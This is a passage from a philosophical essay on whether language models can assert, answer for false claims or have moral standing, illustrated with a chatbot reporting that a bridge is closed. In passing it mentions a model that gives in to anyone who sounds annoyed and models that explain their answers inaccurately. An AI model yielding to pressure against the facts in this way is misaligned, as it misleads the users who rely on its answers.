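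In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, giving a false account of oneself without meaning to deceive.

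This is a problem for *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?* (Kublikowski, 2025), which uses Brandom's account to argue that awareness of one's own rational activity is the fundamental difference between human and artificial intelligence. The shoppers were conscious but unaware of what had influenced them. If answering for a judgment required knowing its causes, people would often be unable to do it.

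We hold people to their claims anyway, partly because what happens afterwards counts as much as the explanation they first give. A shopper who sees the figures can admit that the position probably influenced her, and next time she can look at the stockings in a different order. Her friends can remember that she is easily swayed. A model given the evidence about hints can also produce an admission, and it may check its answers more carefully for the rest of the conversation, but the lesson usually reaches other conversations only if its developers put it there. The experiments on hints therefore show less of a difference between models and people than they seem to, and there is a bigger difference in what happens afterwards.

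### Responsibility and moral standing

If a model could answer for what it says, it might share the blame for a false statement. People might also owe it certain treatment. These are separate matters, since a baby can be wronged long before anyone can blame it. The table shows what each view suggests about both, though most of the entries are inferences from the views.

| View | Who answers for a false "The bridge is closed" | What people would owe the model |
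|---|---|---|
| It is a tool | The people who make it and use it | Nothing |
| It asserts on somebody's behalf | The person or company it speaks for | Nothing |
| It makes proto-assertions (Williams and Bayne) | Mostly people, as with a small child's remarks | Not settled |
| Its assertions are make-believe or simulated (Mallory, Sambrotta) | The people who offer the output or rely on it | Nothing |
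| It must be open to sanction (Butlin and Viebahn) | People, unless the model came to have interests | Consideration for its interests, if it had any |
| It belongs if it can give and ask for reasons (Marchettoni) | The model too, as far as it can defend and withdraw its claims | Reasons, and a hearing for its own |
| It has functional free will (List, Martela) | Perhaps the model, if it meets further conditions | Nothing follows from this alone |

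Butlin and Viebahn's view uncomfortably implies that a company that wanted its chatbot to stand behind its statements would have to build something that could be worse off. What the company did to the chatbot would then matter morally. For example, the company would need to justify running a thousand copies and deleting them in the evening. Marchettoni's view doesn't imply this by itself. If there can be sapience without sentience, as Simonelli proposes, a model might be entitled to an argument without being able to suffer.

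Some would argue in the other direction, from what we owe a model to whether it asserts anything. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their hearers. This is a form of respect, and we ought to respect those who respect us. We don't owe language models that kind of respect, so on this argument they can't be cooperative speakers and can't assert anything either. But a defender of chatbots would want proof that we owe them no such respect. Someone who thought that a model did care about getting things right for its hearers could use the same premises to conclude that we owe it some respect.

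The views agree much more about the present. Even those who think a model might one day share the blame see little point in blaming it now, because it can't compensate the driver or, by itself, carry the lesson into its other conversations. Leighton divides the responsibility among users, the deployers who decide where to use the model, and the developers who choose the training and disclose known weaknesses. If the developers knew that the model gave in to anyone who sounded annoyed, they should have told the town council before it put the chatbot on its website. The council should likewise have told the drivers if it knew that the traffic feed ran an hour late.

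The drivers share responsibility too. A driver might rely on a chatbot when he tells his neighbour that the bridge is closed. If she challenges him, he can refer her to the conversation, but the model may give her a different answer when she asks. Unless the council takes responsibility for what its chatbot says, he will have to defend the claim himself or go and look at the bridge.
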